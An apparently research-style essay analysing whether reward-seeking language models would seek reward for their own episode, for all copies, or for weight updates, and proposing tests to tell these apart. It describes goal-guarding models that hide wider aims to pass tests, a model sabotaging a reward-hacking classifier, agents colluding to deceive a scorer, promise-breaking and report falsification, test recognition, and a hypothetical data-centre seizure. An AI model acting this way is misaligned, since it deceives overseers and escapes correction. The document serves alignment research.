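A language model reads a great deal about AI systems before it receives any reward. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, Woodruff and Mallen point out that people usually write about an AI in the singular and by name, as if all its instances were one thing. Character training, in which a company teaches a model a consistent personality, may strengthen this impression. Anthropic's constitution, for example, is meant to give Claude models a stable identity that all instances share. If a model has absorbed this by the time it first thinks about reward, "my reward" may mean reward for every instance on its weights, or even for every model called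 Claude. Woodruff and Mallen also mention the model that sabotaged research on reward hacking, but they consider it weak evidence because researchers had built it to hack rewards.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If "I" refers to the Assistant, every instance that plays the part has some claim to be "me". But an instance might still not care about the rewards other instances get, just as an actor who plays Hamlet tonight needn't care how another actor's Hamlet goes tomorrow.

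*Models differ in identity propensities* describes two experiments on how firmly models hold such ideas. The researchers put a description of what the model is into its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They showed the model several alternative descriptions, in random order and under neutral labels, and asked it to rate switching to each.

The first experiment compared seven descriptions on 15 models from six companies, with ten trials per combination and a scale from −2 to +2. A description of the model as its weights averaged +0.59 and a complete rewording averaged +0.58, so the models were responding to the meaning, not the phrasing. A self-contradictory description averaged −1.72.

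The second experiment offered 13 models six accounts of where the self begins and ends. The last column below gives the reading that each account would suggest to a reward-seeker.

| Description | What "me" covers | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | This conversation | Own-episode |
| Collective | All instances running now | Type, limited to the present |
| Weights | The trained weights | Type, for episodes on these weights |
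| Lineage | The model family across versions | Type, including successors |
| Character | A set of dispositions | Type, wherever the character appears |
| Scaffolded system | The model with its memory, tools and social context | Depends on which instances share the memory |

For comparison, a seventh description told the model only its name and that it was an AI assistant. Starting from this minimal description, 11 of the 13 models rated Character highest, and Instance was the least attractive of the six overall. But models given the Instance description rated it 4.95 out of 5, almost the same as the 4.96 that models given Character gave Character. Models given any of the six made it their top choice in 75 to 96% of trials, while models given the minimal description preferred to switch in 84% of trials.

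A paragraph of text can therefore change what a model takes itself to be, at least in its answers, but the size of the effect varies between models. The description a model already had explained between 15 and 55% of the variation in its ratings. Grok 4.1 was at the top of that range and favoured whichever description it had more strongly than any other model did, though it rated Instance at only 1.18 when it started from the minimal description. GPT-5.2 favoured Instance more than most models and never made Collective its top choice, even when Collective was its own description. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's efforts to suppress self-replicating personas also made the model avoid identifying as a collective.

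The models were rating descriptions, with no reward at stake, and some of the effect may come from models favouring whatever the system prompt contains. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* found that models sometimes prefer to keep a contradictory description when they could switch to a coherent one, although the tendency was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. But *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites work by Douglas and colleagues in which such framing influenced behaviour as well as self-reports. So anyone assessing a training run should read the system prompts used in it. A prompt that describes the model as a single conversation probably starts it closer to the own-episode reading than one that describes it as a model running in thousands of places.

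### When one episode can affect another

Training can favour one reading over another only if they lead to different scores. Woodruff and Mallen's main argument for the own-episode reading is that the readings do lead to different scores when episodes affect each other. In the running example, a copy that follows the type reading gives up 0.4 of its own score to help another copy. In confession training, such a copy may stay silent to protect later rewards.

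A model with a wider scope might also try to change the training environment, for instance by influencing the evaluator or leaving clues for later episodes. Suppose leaving a clue lowers the current score by 0.05 and raises each of the next twenty scores by 0.1. A copy on the type reading leaves the clue because the total rises by 1.95. But as with B's help, training links the act only to the loss of 0.05, so it makes the act less likely. If a monitor notices the clue and penalises it, the act becomes even less likely.

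The speed of this effect depends on how common such episodes are. Suppose a single weight sets the probability p that an instance follows the type reading, and that it otherwise follows the own-episode reading. Under REINFORCE, the average change in that weight per update is

α × p × (1 − p) × (average score on the type reading − average score on the own-episode reading)

Say that p starts at 0.8 and α is 0.4. One episode in ten offers B's choice from the running example, and both readings score the same in all the others. The type reading then costs 0.04 per episode on average, and p falls to 0.5 after about 410 updates. If only one episode in a hundred offers the choice, the same fall takes about 4,100 updates. If none does, p stays at 0.8 on average however long training lasts. (The calculation leaves out A's gain, which favours neither reading if A would get the help whichever one it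 followed.)

The factor p × (1 − p) also shows why starting points tend to persist. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so a rare pattern initially grows about 25 times more slowly than a common one with the same advantage. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, with "rich-get-richer" dynamics among its main ideas.

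The calculation assumes that the training algorithm keeps each episode's credit separate. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, Q-learning and population-based training often failed to do this.

### Tasks that several instances share

Contact between instances doesn't always favour the own-episode reading. Meinke, responding to arguments that training will produce self-locating or "indexical" goals, finds it plausible that multi-agent training would do so, but describes another kind of training that gives a model an incentive to identify with its other instances. In this training, a long task can fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so the software replaces the transcript with a summary and the model carries on from there. An agent may also hand parts of its work to sub-agents that run on the same weights.

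For example, suppose an instance near the start of a long task can spend time writing careful notes for its successors. The whole task scores 0.9 with the notes and 0.5 without them. The table gives the score that training would use to reinforce each model's choice, and includes a model that cares only about the work in its own context window.

| Training task | Own context window only | Own-episode reading | Type reading |
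|---|---|---|---|
| Independent task | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Long task with one score | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B's choice, with separate scores | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The long task discourages the narrowest concern, but it doesn't favour the type reading over the own-episode reading, because all the instances that work on it share one reward and so belong to one episode. If Meinke is right, the effect must come through the model's idea of itself. A model that has completed thousands of tasks by treating other instances as itself might continue to do so when their rewards are separate. This wider idea of self would then be what Soubki and colleagues call trait hitchhiking, since it would spread by accompanying behaviour that scores well.

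Meinke expects that training of this sort is currently much more common than training in which agents compete, but gives no figures. Woodruff and Mallen also think current training on automatically checkable tasks lacks multi-agent dynamics. They expect this to change as companies train models to debate each other or work on shared code. Developers can count how many of their episodes let separately scored instances affect each other, and how many give several instances a single score.

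### Models that hide a wider aim

A model may keep the type reading even when training penalises it. Woodruff and Mallen call a model goal-guarding if it gives up some of what it wants during training so that training won't change its goal. In the running example, a goal-guarding B would like to help A but finishes its own subtask and scores 1.0, so the training algorithm has nothing to correct. Each refusal lowers total reward by 0.3. If B refuses a hundred times in training and then helps ten thousand times after release, it gives up 30 points to gain 3,000.

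To keep training from changing its goal, a model has to understand how training would change it, plan around that and avoid mistakes. Woodruff and Mallen give three reasons why models that want reward beyond the episode might be especially bad at this. First, some may care only about the near future, so a change to their goals next month wouldn't matter to them. Second, the change may be small, because training only has to alter what the model counts as "me" and can leave its interest in reward intact. Third, a model that wants reward for all its copies can gain some whenever it has a chance to cover for one of them, and each time it does so, training pushes against its goal. A model that wants paperclips has little reason to take such risks, because it knows it can't get many paperclips during training.

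On the other hand, a reward-seeker already pays close attention to how developers evaluate it, which is much of what goal-guarding requires. The developers' tests may also favour models that hide their aims. For example, if the tests catch 80% of the models that don't hide their aims but only 20% of those that do, a model that hides its aims is four times as likely to pass.

| Model | Candidates | Candidates that pass | Share of those that pass |
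|---|---|---|---|
| Own-episode | 60 | 12 | 37.5% |
| Wider scope, not hidden | 20 | 4 | 12.5% |
| Wider scope, hidden | 20 | 16 | 50% |

In this example, models with hidden wider aims go from a fifth of the candidates to half of the models the company might release. The tests would also favour a deployment influence-seeker, which has its own reason to look acceptable.

A model's scope can also widen gradually. In the running example, B finishes its own subtask unless it weights A's score at more than 57% of its own. If that weight drifted from 0 to 30%, B would make the same choice and get the same score, so training wouldn't reverse the drift. Woodruff and Mallen expect this drift to continue after release, because a model that cares about later episodes has a reason to leave notes persuading other instances to care about them too. An own-episode seeker has no comparable reason to persuade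 other instances to care only about their own episodes.

### Woodruff and Mallen's estimates

Woodruff, the lead author, tentatively divides the probability among reward-seekers in near-future deployments as follows.

| Kind of reward-seeker | Probability |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, without goal-guarding | 20% |
| Beyond-episode, with goal-guarding | 25% |

These are personal judgements, not modelled or experimental results. They apply only if the model is one of these three kinds of reward-seeker. If the chance of that were 20%, the chance that it was on-episode would be 11% and the chance that it was beyond-episode would be 9%. The list has no separate entry for models that want the update.

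Woodruff gives four main reasons for thinking on-episode reward-seeking is more likely. Near-future models probably won't be very good at goal-guarding, their idea of self seems easy to change, and their training will probably include some interaction between episodes. Claude Opus 4.6 also occasionally expresses concern about the end of a conversation, which suggests it partly identifies with the instance. The first reason will weaken as models get better at planning and at understanding their situation. The identity experiments support the second, but if training can easily narrow a model's idea of self, a system prompt or a colleague's notes can easily widen it. Woodruff speculates that philosophical reflection could widen it too, if a model came to see the boundary between episodes as arbitrary.

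### What the mathematics of training predicts

*Physics of RL*, a recent paper on the dynamics of reinforcement learning, examines when reward-seeking will emerge at all. It treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not. Whether reward-seeking emerges depends on how much better reward-seeking attempts score, how quickly each approach improves with practice, and how far learning on one task carries over to others. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts with higher scores and the competing task-specific habit doesn't improve too quickly. It can also win from an equal start if it improves much faster.

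Additional tasks help reward-seeking if it carries over to them at least as well as narrower skills do. In that case, each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking increases the number of varied tasks needed to produce it by about the same factor. If that factor were three, a hundredfold drop would require nine times as many tasks.

The toy model predicts more reward-seeking as training becomes more varied, but it doesn't predict whose reward the trained model will seek. Meinke explains in a discussion of the toy model that it isn't about how a model conceives of reward. If we added the own-episode and type readings to it, both would score the same on independent tasks, so a greater variety of those tasks wouldn't favour either reading. The own-episode reading would have an advantage only on tasks in which one episode affects another.

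Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers could in principle use it to compare the readings, but they would first need to tell which reading guided each attempt. They would also need a model that seeks reward, and training on checkable tasks doesn't always produce one, as vigji's null result with Olmo 3 shows.

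### Assessing a particular training run

Someone who has access to the training code and the developers' records can look for the following features.

| Feature of the run | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| Earlier training presents all instances as one self | Type |
| System prompts present the model as a single conversation | Own-episode |
| Separately scored episodes can affect each other | Own-episode, or a hidden type reading if the model plans well |
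| All episodes are independent | Whichever reading the model started with |
| One score often covers several instances | Own-episode or type, with a possible push towards type through the model's idea of itself |
| The algorithm makes several clipped updates on each batch | Possibly update |
| Developers choose between whole models by their combined results | Type, or update in the form of deployment influence |
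| Developers discard models that fail behavioural tests | Update in the form of deployment influence, or a hidden type reading |
| Instances share a memory after release | Type, through gradual drift |

The order of training also matters. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a model that gets caught a few times using a particular trick early on, learns to avoid it, and may then never try a subtler version that would have worked. Likewise, a model that starts with a wide idea of self might lose it if interacting episodes come early in training, but learn to hide it if they come late, when the model can plan. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* concedes that its method won't be much help if such early accidents have a large effect.

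Suppose a reviewer is assessing a coding model and is fairly sure that it seeks reward. Character training taught the model that all its instances are one self. In its reinforcement learning records, 30% of episodes gave one score to several sub-agents, the rest were independent, and separately scored episodes never affected each other. The reviewer could start from Woodruff's estimated odds of 45 to 55 for a wider scope. That estimate assumes some interaction between episodes, so its absence here should raise the odds. If the reviewer judges that these features together double the odds, they become 90 to 55, a probability of about 62%. With a factor of 1.5, the probability would be about 55%. In either case, the reviewer shouldn't rely on the model's copies to report each other without testing the model directly.

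## Testing which reading a model holds

A reviewer can only estimate from the design of a training run how likely each reading is, so they also have to look at how the model behaves. They first need to check whether it wants reward at all. An instance that refuses to help a copy may be protecting its own score, or it may just want to finish the program its user asked for.

### Whether the model seeks reward

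Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about what the grader rewards by training them further on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on this information, so the models had no example to imitate. A researcher could instead write in the prompt that the grader rewards a certain coding style and see whether the model adopts it, but a capable model may recognise the statement as part of a test.

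Teaching a model one belief isn't enough. Suppose it learns that the grader rewards a certain way of writing lists and then starts writing them that way. It may want reward, or it may have concluded that users like the style too. The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style f and that users prefer the opposite, while a second copy learned the reverse. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines the result as

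Grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy uses the style in 90% of its programs and the second in 10%, the gap is +80 points. A model that followed users to the same extent would have a gap of −80, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

The researchers applied the same method to honesty, using checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (versions saved partway through training). Each model could finish a coding task only by using a file-editing tool that it had to promise a supervisor not to use. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

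| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. The difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

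Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, before and after other researchers trained it to cheat on programming tests. Its average grader gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 to 15 points.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target each time on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. A gap near zero is also hard to interpret, because it may mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't recall what the documents had taught it. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times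 to get reliable results.

A large gap still doesn't show whose reward the model wants. The promise test involves one instance and one score, so under all three readings the model has reason to break the promise if the grader rewards finishing. The researchers' definition of reward-seeking covers all three readings, as well as models that want reward only as a means to something else.

### Choices on which the readings disagree

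The running example already provides one choice that separates the readings: B can finish its own subtask or help A.

Another test gives B time for only one of two tasks. The first would earn a score of 0.9, which developers only log, and the second would earn 0.6, which they train on. A model that wants the number used in training, on either the own-episode or the type reading, takes the second task, while one that values the recorded number takes the first. For a model that wants its actions reinforced, the choice depends on the baseline. If the baseline is 0.5, the second task has an advantage of +0.1 and the model takes it. If the baseline is 0.8, the advantage is −0.2, so the model prefers the logged task, which wouldn't change its weights. Running the test with both baselines would distinguish a model that wants updates from one that wants reward.

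The developers could also offer an update with no visible score. B chooses between a graded task, on which it will score exactly the baseline of 0.8, and an ungraded task. The developers will train the model to imitate whatever B does on the ungraded task. The graded task brings a reward of 0.8, but no reinforcement because the score equals the baseline. The ungraded task brings only reinforcement, through the imitation training. A model that holds the own-episode or type reading will choose the graded task if the imitation training wouldn't affect later scores, while a model that holds the update reading will choose the ungraded one.

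The last choice involves sibling attempts under group-relative scoring. Suppose B has solved a task that its three siblings will fail unless B sends them the solution. Sending it takes B no effort, and B scores 1 either way, so if B seeks only its own episode's reward, it has no preference. Under the type reading, B shares the solution because that raises the group's total reward from 1 to 4. If B wants its own actions reinforced, it keeps the solution to itself, because sharing would reduce its advantage under GRPO from 1.73 to zero.

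| Choice | Own-episode | Type | Update: own actions reinforced | Update: pattern spreads | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish own subtask or help a copy | Finish | Help | Finish | Help if the pattern also largely guides the copy | Run in a similar form |
| Logged score of 0.9 or trained-on score of 0.6 | Trained-on | Trained-on | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline | Proposed |
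| Score with no update or update with no score | Score | Score | Update | Update | Proposed |
| Share a solution with siblings or keep it | Either | Share | Keep | Keep, or either if the pattern guides every attempt equally | Proposed |

Under GRPO, adding a small bonus for sharing would spoil the last test, even though it would lead an own-episode seeker to share instead of choosing arbitrarily. If B scored 1.01 and its siblings scored 1, dividing by the tiny standard deviation would bring B's advantage back up to 1.73. A copy that wanted its own actions reinforced would then have no reason to keep the solution. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so sharing would give such a copy an advantage of 0.0075, compared with 0.75 for keeping the solution.

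A kind model would also help its copies. To separate kindness from a desire for reward, the developers could give A a faulty grader and let B either repair A's program or tamper with the tests. A kind B would repair the program, even though the faulty grader wouldn't raise A's score for it. If B wants reward wherever it occurs, it would tamper with the tests so that the broken program passed.

### A trial with credits

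Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, gave models a choice close to the first one. They placed GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated economy where each instance earns credits and pays for its own computing. In one kind of choice, the model could take 40β credits for itself or let another instance have 40. If it is equally likely to do either when β is 0.5, it values a credit for the other instance half as much as one for itself. The β at which both options are equally likely is therefore the weight w from the running example, where B helps A if w is above about 0.57.

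Sol gave its partner a weight of 1 when the prompt described the partner as Sol's continuation, as a "fork" of Sol, or as a different model with similar goals. The partner therefore didn't need to share Sol's parameters to get that weight. Credits work like money in this economy, so a partner with similar goals could spend them on things that Sol wanted too. Fable gave nearly every partner a weight of 1, whether or not it was a copy. A model's generosity to a copy is weak evidence of how it sees its copies if it is equally generous to strangers.

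One version of the prompt resembled training more closely. It described the exercise as a simulated evaluation used in training and defined each model's reward as its credits at the end of the episode, averaged over many runs. Under this prompt, Sol and GLM became much less generous, as the own-episode reading predicts. Fable began to value credits for its copies more than credits for other models.

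From its behaviour, Fable seems to hold the type reading, with a scope limited to copies that share its weights. But a copy that wanted only its own credits might behave the same way if it expected the other copy to choose as it does. With β at 0.5, two copies that take turns choosing average 20 credits each if both always give and 10 if both always keep. To rule out this explanation, researchers could tell the instance that no other instance will ever face the choice, so that its own choice can't predict what it will receive from others.

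Perrault and Wilder used another method to separate concern for a partner from hope of a favour in return. In some trials, the prompt stated that future partners would see the model's choices. Fable hardly changed, but Sol and GLM became more generous, which suggests that they cared about their reputations. The researchers also let the models give up tasks they preferred so that a partner could have tasks the partner preferred. A pleasant task is harder to exchange for other things than money is, so giving one up is better evidence that the model cares about the partner. Sol did so about half the time for its own continuation and less often for others.

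These results depend heavily on wording. Sol usually let its own instance shut down if its "continuation" would gain 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a "fork", even though the two descriptions were otherwise identical. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) also found that whether a model treats an identical deployment as itself depends on the idea of self that researchers have given it. Perrault and Wilder doubt that their results predict what current models would do in other settings. The prompt also told the models what their reward was, so the experiment shows how they act on that description, not whether they already wanted reward.

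### The model that weakened a classifier

The sabotage experiment that Meinke, Woodruff and Mallen discuss comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that had learned reward hacking, or getting high scores without doing the task properly, in programming environments taken from real training. They asked it to write a prompt for a classifier that would detect reward hacking and other worrying reasoning. In one transcript, the model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without being obvious about it, and then wrote a faulty prompt.

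The classifier would never have run on the model's own episode, so weakening it couldn't help the model avoid detection there. A model on the own-episode reading would have written a good classifier prompt if it expected the grader to reward good work. A model on the type reading would have had a reason to weaken the classifier, because other instances could then keep getting reward for cheating.

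The update reading explains the sabotage equally well. Developers could use a good classifier to train away cheating, so a pattern that includes cheating lasts longer if the classifier fails. The model may also not have been thinking about reward at all. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that learning to hack rewards can lead a model to misbehave much more widely, including in situations unlike its training. Such a model might sabotage a classifier because it has become inclined to sabotage in general.

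Researchers could separate some of these explanations by asking the same model to write several classifiers.

| Explanation | Reward hacking by later versions of this model | Reward hacking by another company's model | Email spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-episode reading | Writes it well | Writes it well | Writes it well |
| Type reading, this model's weights | Weakens it | Writes it well | Writes it well |
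| Type reading, any AI | Weakens it | Weakens it | Writes it well |
| Update reading | Weakens it | Writes it well | Writes it well |
| General tendency to sabotage | Weakens it | Weakens it | Weakens it |

The update reading and the narrower type reading predict the same row of results, so telling them apart would take another test, such as the choice between a score and an update. The transcript counts against a strict own-episode reading for that model. It supports the type reading only slightly, because general misbehaviour would explain the sabotage even if the model didn't care about other instances' scores.

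### Agents that risked their own scores

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills and accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and many worked together to deceive the program that scored them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts because the results might help the others.

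This resembles B giving up part of its own score to help A, but many of the volunteers had little to lose. Some agents tried to recruit others that had nearly used up their budgets, or that had seen a forbidden answer and believed the scorer would disqualify them. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

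Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of a hundred other agents by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.01 of a point and the others gain 1.0 in total, which is worthwhile if w is above 0.01. A slight habit of helpfulness would be enough, and Wijk and colleagues found a general inclination to help "peers". The agents may also have treated messages from a recruiter as instructions, without comparing anyone's scores.

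A controlled version would vary how much an agent gives up by volunteering. Researchers could give agents a 1%, 30% or 90% chance of passing, keep the benefit to the others at 1.0, and see which agents volunteer. On the type reading, even the agents with a 90% chance would volunteer. An agent with w = 0.1 would volunteer only if its own chance was below 10%.

### Honest tests

In an honest test, developers make a model a real offer and tell it the truth about its situation. In Redwood Research's version, they give the model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated system and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model can work out that developers may refuse to release it if it takes the reward. Redwood Research expects an own-episode seeker to take it anyway, since it doesn't care what happens after the episode.

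The predictions of the other readings depend on the size of the offer. Suppose an instance would earn 0.6 by working normally and 1.0 by accepting, and the developers would respond with retraining that lowers each of a hundred later scores by 0.3. On the type reading, accepting gains 0.4 and loses 30, so the model declines. But if the developers offered control of a whole training process, the model could run a million episodes and give each one a reward of 1, so it would accept as long as those episodes fell within its scope.

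| Reading | One maximum score | Control of an isolated training process |
|---|---|---|
| Own-episode | Accept | Accept |
| Type | Decline if later episodes would lose more | Accept if the new episodes count |
| Update: own actions reinforced | Accept if the score changes the weights | Accept if changes to the isolated copy count |
| Update: influence after release | Decline | Decline |

A developer should therefore make the larger offer to find any kind of reward-seeker, and offer a single score to tell the own-episode reading from the type reading. Neither offer would expose an influence-seeker, but Redwood Research suggests that developers might persuade one with modest ambitions to reveal itself by offering it some harmless work after release.

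Redwood Research also expects that a small long-term motive wouldn't change a reward-seeker's answer, because the immediate gain is so large. That depends on the numbers. In the example with a single score, a model that gives later episodes more than 1.3% of the weight it gives its own would decline, because 0.013 × 30 is about 0.4. Developers could weaken the motive's effect by testing a version they already plan to retire, so that accepting wouldn't reduce the reward in later episodes. The test would then no longer distinguish the type reading, but developers would have a better chance of finding out whether the model wants reward.

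The model also has to believe the offer. Suppose an own-episode seeker thinks the offer is real with probability q, and that otherwise the developers will interrupt it and give it a score of zero. Accepting is worth q and working normally is worth 0.6, so it accepts only if q is above 0.6. A model that declines may therefore be a distrustful reward-seeker. Redwood Research suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to trust them, though neither might work. Training the model not to accept such offers could make matters worse, because it might just learn to distrust honest tests.

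### When the model recognises the test

Højmark and colleagues also tried the simpler method of describing the grader's preferences in the prompt, and found that a test's results can change a lot once the model recognises it. With this method, the late o3 checkpoint no longer appeared consistently more reward-seeking than the early one. Adding one line that encouraged GPT-5.5 to think about the task's purpose changed its grader gap from +19 to −9 points in one comparison and from +40 to −5 in another.

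Some of the models treated the stated preference as a trap. One imagined that other graders were the real ones and would reward it for choosing what users wanted, so it chose against the grader in the prompt.

A test of the three readings could fail in the same way. Suppose B must choose between finishing for 1.0 and helping A for 0.6, but thinks there is a probability q that the researchers are testing cooperation and will give it an extra point for helping. Its expected reward for helping is then 0.6 + q. An own-episode seeker therefore helps whenever q is above 0.4, and the researchers might mistake it for a model that holds the type reading.

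Reading the model's reasoning only partly solves this problem. In the trials by Perrault and Wilder, 19% of the GLM responses checked mentioned that the situation might be a test or artificial. When the prompt stated that it was an evaluation, that share rose to 46%, and Fable's rose from 4% to 29%. Sol mentioned the possibility in 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. Most responses didn't mention an evaluation even when the prompt did, so the lack of a mention is poor evidence that a model hasn't noticed.

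Researchers could instead adapt the training on invented documents to test scope. One copy of the model would learn that a comment in shared code raises other instances' scores but slightly lowers the score of the instance that writes it. A second copy would learn that the comment lowers the writer's score by the same amount but doesn't affect anyone else's. Both copies would also learn that the comment doesn't help users or the other instances' work. A model that holds the type reading should write the comment much more often after the first training than after the second, while an own-episode seeker should avoid it after both. No one appears to have run this experiment. It would need checks similar to those for the original method, including tests on models deliberately trained to hold each reading.

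### Playing a role or seeking reward as a means

A model may follow a reward hint because it thinks the task is a game in which it is supposed to. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the instructions call for one kind of number, while a stray line of data suggests that the grader rewards odd ones. A late o3 checkpoint from before safety training often followed the hint. To rule out simple confusion, the researchers told the model that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to. The checkpoint still sometimes followed it.

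The checkpoint was selective about which details in the prompt it used. It didn't follow the hint when the data labelled the number a cost or a loss, but it could still follow one written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. When the prompt warned that a person would review the reasoning behind any violation, it sometimes treated this as a bluff. In other tests, it reasoned that the developers wanted to see whether it was cunning enough. An instance that gives up its score for a copy might likewise be acting out a story about loyal robots. Researchers can check for this by varying the story while keeping the scores the same.

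It is also hard to tell whether a model wants reward only as a means to something else. Commenters on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about whether its results rule this out. One argued that the environment works somewhat like an honest test, because a model with long-term aims would be foolish to reveal itself for such a trivial reward. The checkpoint was therefore probably close to an own-episode seeker. Another replied that the checkpoint often expected to escape detection or decided that the developers wanted the behaviour. Even if it expected to get caught, it could reasonably think that developers wouldn't heavily retrain a model over a small trick with odd numbers. A model with long-term aims might then follow the hint out of habit, because pursuing reward had worked so well in training.

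A larger consequence for following the hint would make the two explanations easier to separate. The developers could commit to discarding the current version if any instance followed the hint, and tell the model so. An own-episode seeker would still follow it. If it believed the developers, a model that wanted reward in order to survive training would refuse, and so would a model on the type reading that expected to lose later rewards. To distinguish those two, the developers could promise that discarding this version would give other instances more reward in total, for example by running many easy episodes on the same weights before deleting them. The model on the type reading would then follow the hint, while the model that wanted to survive would still refuse.

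## Judging a model in use, where no reward may be coming

Tests of the three readings offer the model a score or an update, but a released model often gets neither. An instance with fixed weights may answer a customer's question without the answer being graded or used in training. If that instance wants "my reward", the phrase may refer to nothing.

A lack of reward affects the own-episode reading most. The utility of instance i is r(eᵢ), so if the episode has no reward, the function can't rank the instance's options. Setting the missing reward to zero doesn't help, because every option then scores zero. On the type reading, a released copy can still care about reward in other episodes, which its work might affect if, for instance, it maintains the code that trains other copies. On the update reading, a copy that wants its own actions reinforced has nothing to aim for, but a deployment influence-seeker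 does, because the developers could still withdraw the model.

Redwood Research thinks it is unclear how a reward-seeker would behave in this position. It expects developers to do what it takes to make such a model behave reasonably, which may include training it on real use. Even without that training, the model may well act as though it were still being scored.

### Acting as if in training

Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of model. A conditioning model does whatever would be best if it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. A non-conditioning model gives reward less weight as it becomes more confident that nobody is training it, so its other motives have more influence.

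In the running example, suppose B is working for a customer and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in training. If it is, finishing its own subtask will score 1.0 and helping A will score 0.6. B also cares slightly about the customer's project, and the improvement from helping A is worth 0.1 to B whether or not it is in training.

| Kind of model | Value of finishing | Value of helping A | Choice |
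|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 1.0 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | Finish |
| Non-conditioning | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.16 | Help |

The non-conditioning model helps whenever its credence in being trained is below 25%, because at 25% the expected reward it gives up by helping (0.25 × 0.4) equals the 0.1 it places on the project. Without its interest in the project, it would finish its own subtask even at 10% credence, since the expected reward is 0.10 for finishing and 0.06 for helping. A low credence therefore changes the choice only if the model has some motive besides reward.

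That other motive also determines how the copies relate to each other. If A and B both want the customer's project to succeed, they become aligned with each other as reward loses its influence. A shared wish to escape supervision would also align them, with much worse results. Redwood Research thinks a slightly virtuous non-conditioning model might do safety research or monitor other AIs better once it believed it was outside training.

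Training gives conditioning models some advantage, because a non-conditioning model will sometimes mistake training for real use and neglect its score. But this advantage may be small. If B's credence in being trained never falls below 40% during training, both kinds of model always finish their own subtask and earn the same scores. They behave differently only after release, when the credence drops to 10%. To tell which kind they have, a developer would need to see how the model behaves when it has very strong evidence that it isn't in training.

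A conditioning model also has to work out what sort of training it might be in. Redwood Research expects it to imagine the most likely possibility, based on its past training. B finishes its own subtask if it imagines a separate score for each of the two, but helps A if it imagines one score for the whole project. Two copies with the same reading could imagine different set-ups and so treat each other differently.

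A model might instead try to make training more likely, which Redwood Research treats as a separate question. Suppose an ordinary good answer would score 1.0 and has a 10% chance of being used in training, while a strange, mediocre one would score 0.5 and has a 50% chance. If an answer that isn't used in training earns zero, the strange answer has the higher expected reward, 0.25 versus 0.10. A conditioning model would still give the good answer, because it compares only the scores the answers would get in training.

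### Scores that arrive after the work

A company might store a month of conversations, grade a tenth of them later and train on the results. Each graded conversation then has a reward, so "my reward" has something to refer to. The instance has finished by then, but that is normally true in ordinary training too. On the update reading, it matters which weights the company trains. If the company uses the old conversations to train a successor, a copy gets what it wants only if it counts the successor's weights as its own.

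Developers can also change a score they have already given, a possibility Cotra raised in a discussion with readers of *Without specific countermeasures*. If they discover a month later that an action was worse than it looked, they can lower its reward and run the training update again. Cotra considers this natural for a company to do, because a later judgement can account for more of the action's consequences. Training would then favour models that care about the score after all corrections.

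Caring about the final score can make a model prefer honest work. Suppose a shortcut scores 0.9 today, but there is a 30% chance that an audit will lower the score to 0.1. The shortcut's expected final score is 0.66, so a model that takes the possible audit into account prefers honest work that scores 0.7. However, the same model might accept a score of zero today for an 80% chance of seizing the data centre and changing the score to 1.0 itself, because its expected final score would then be 0.8.

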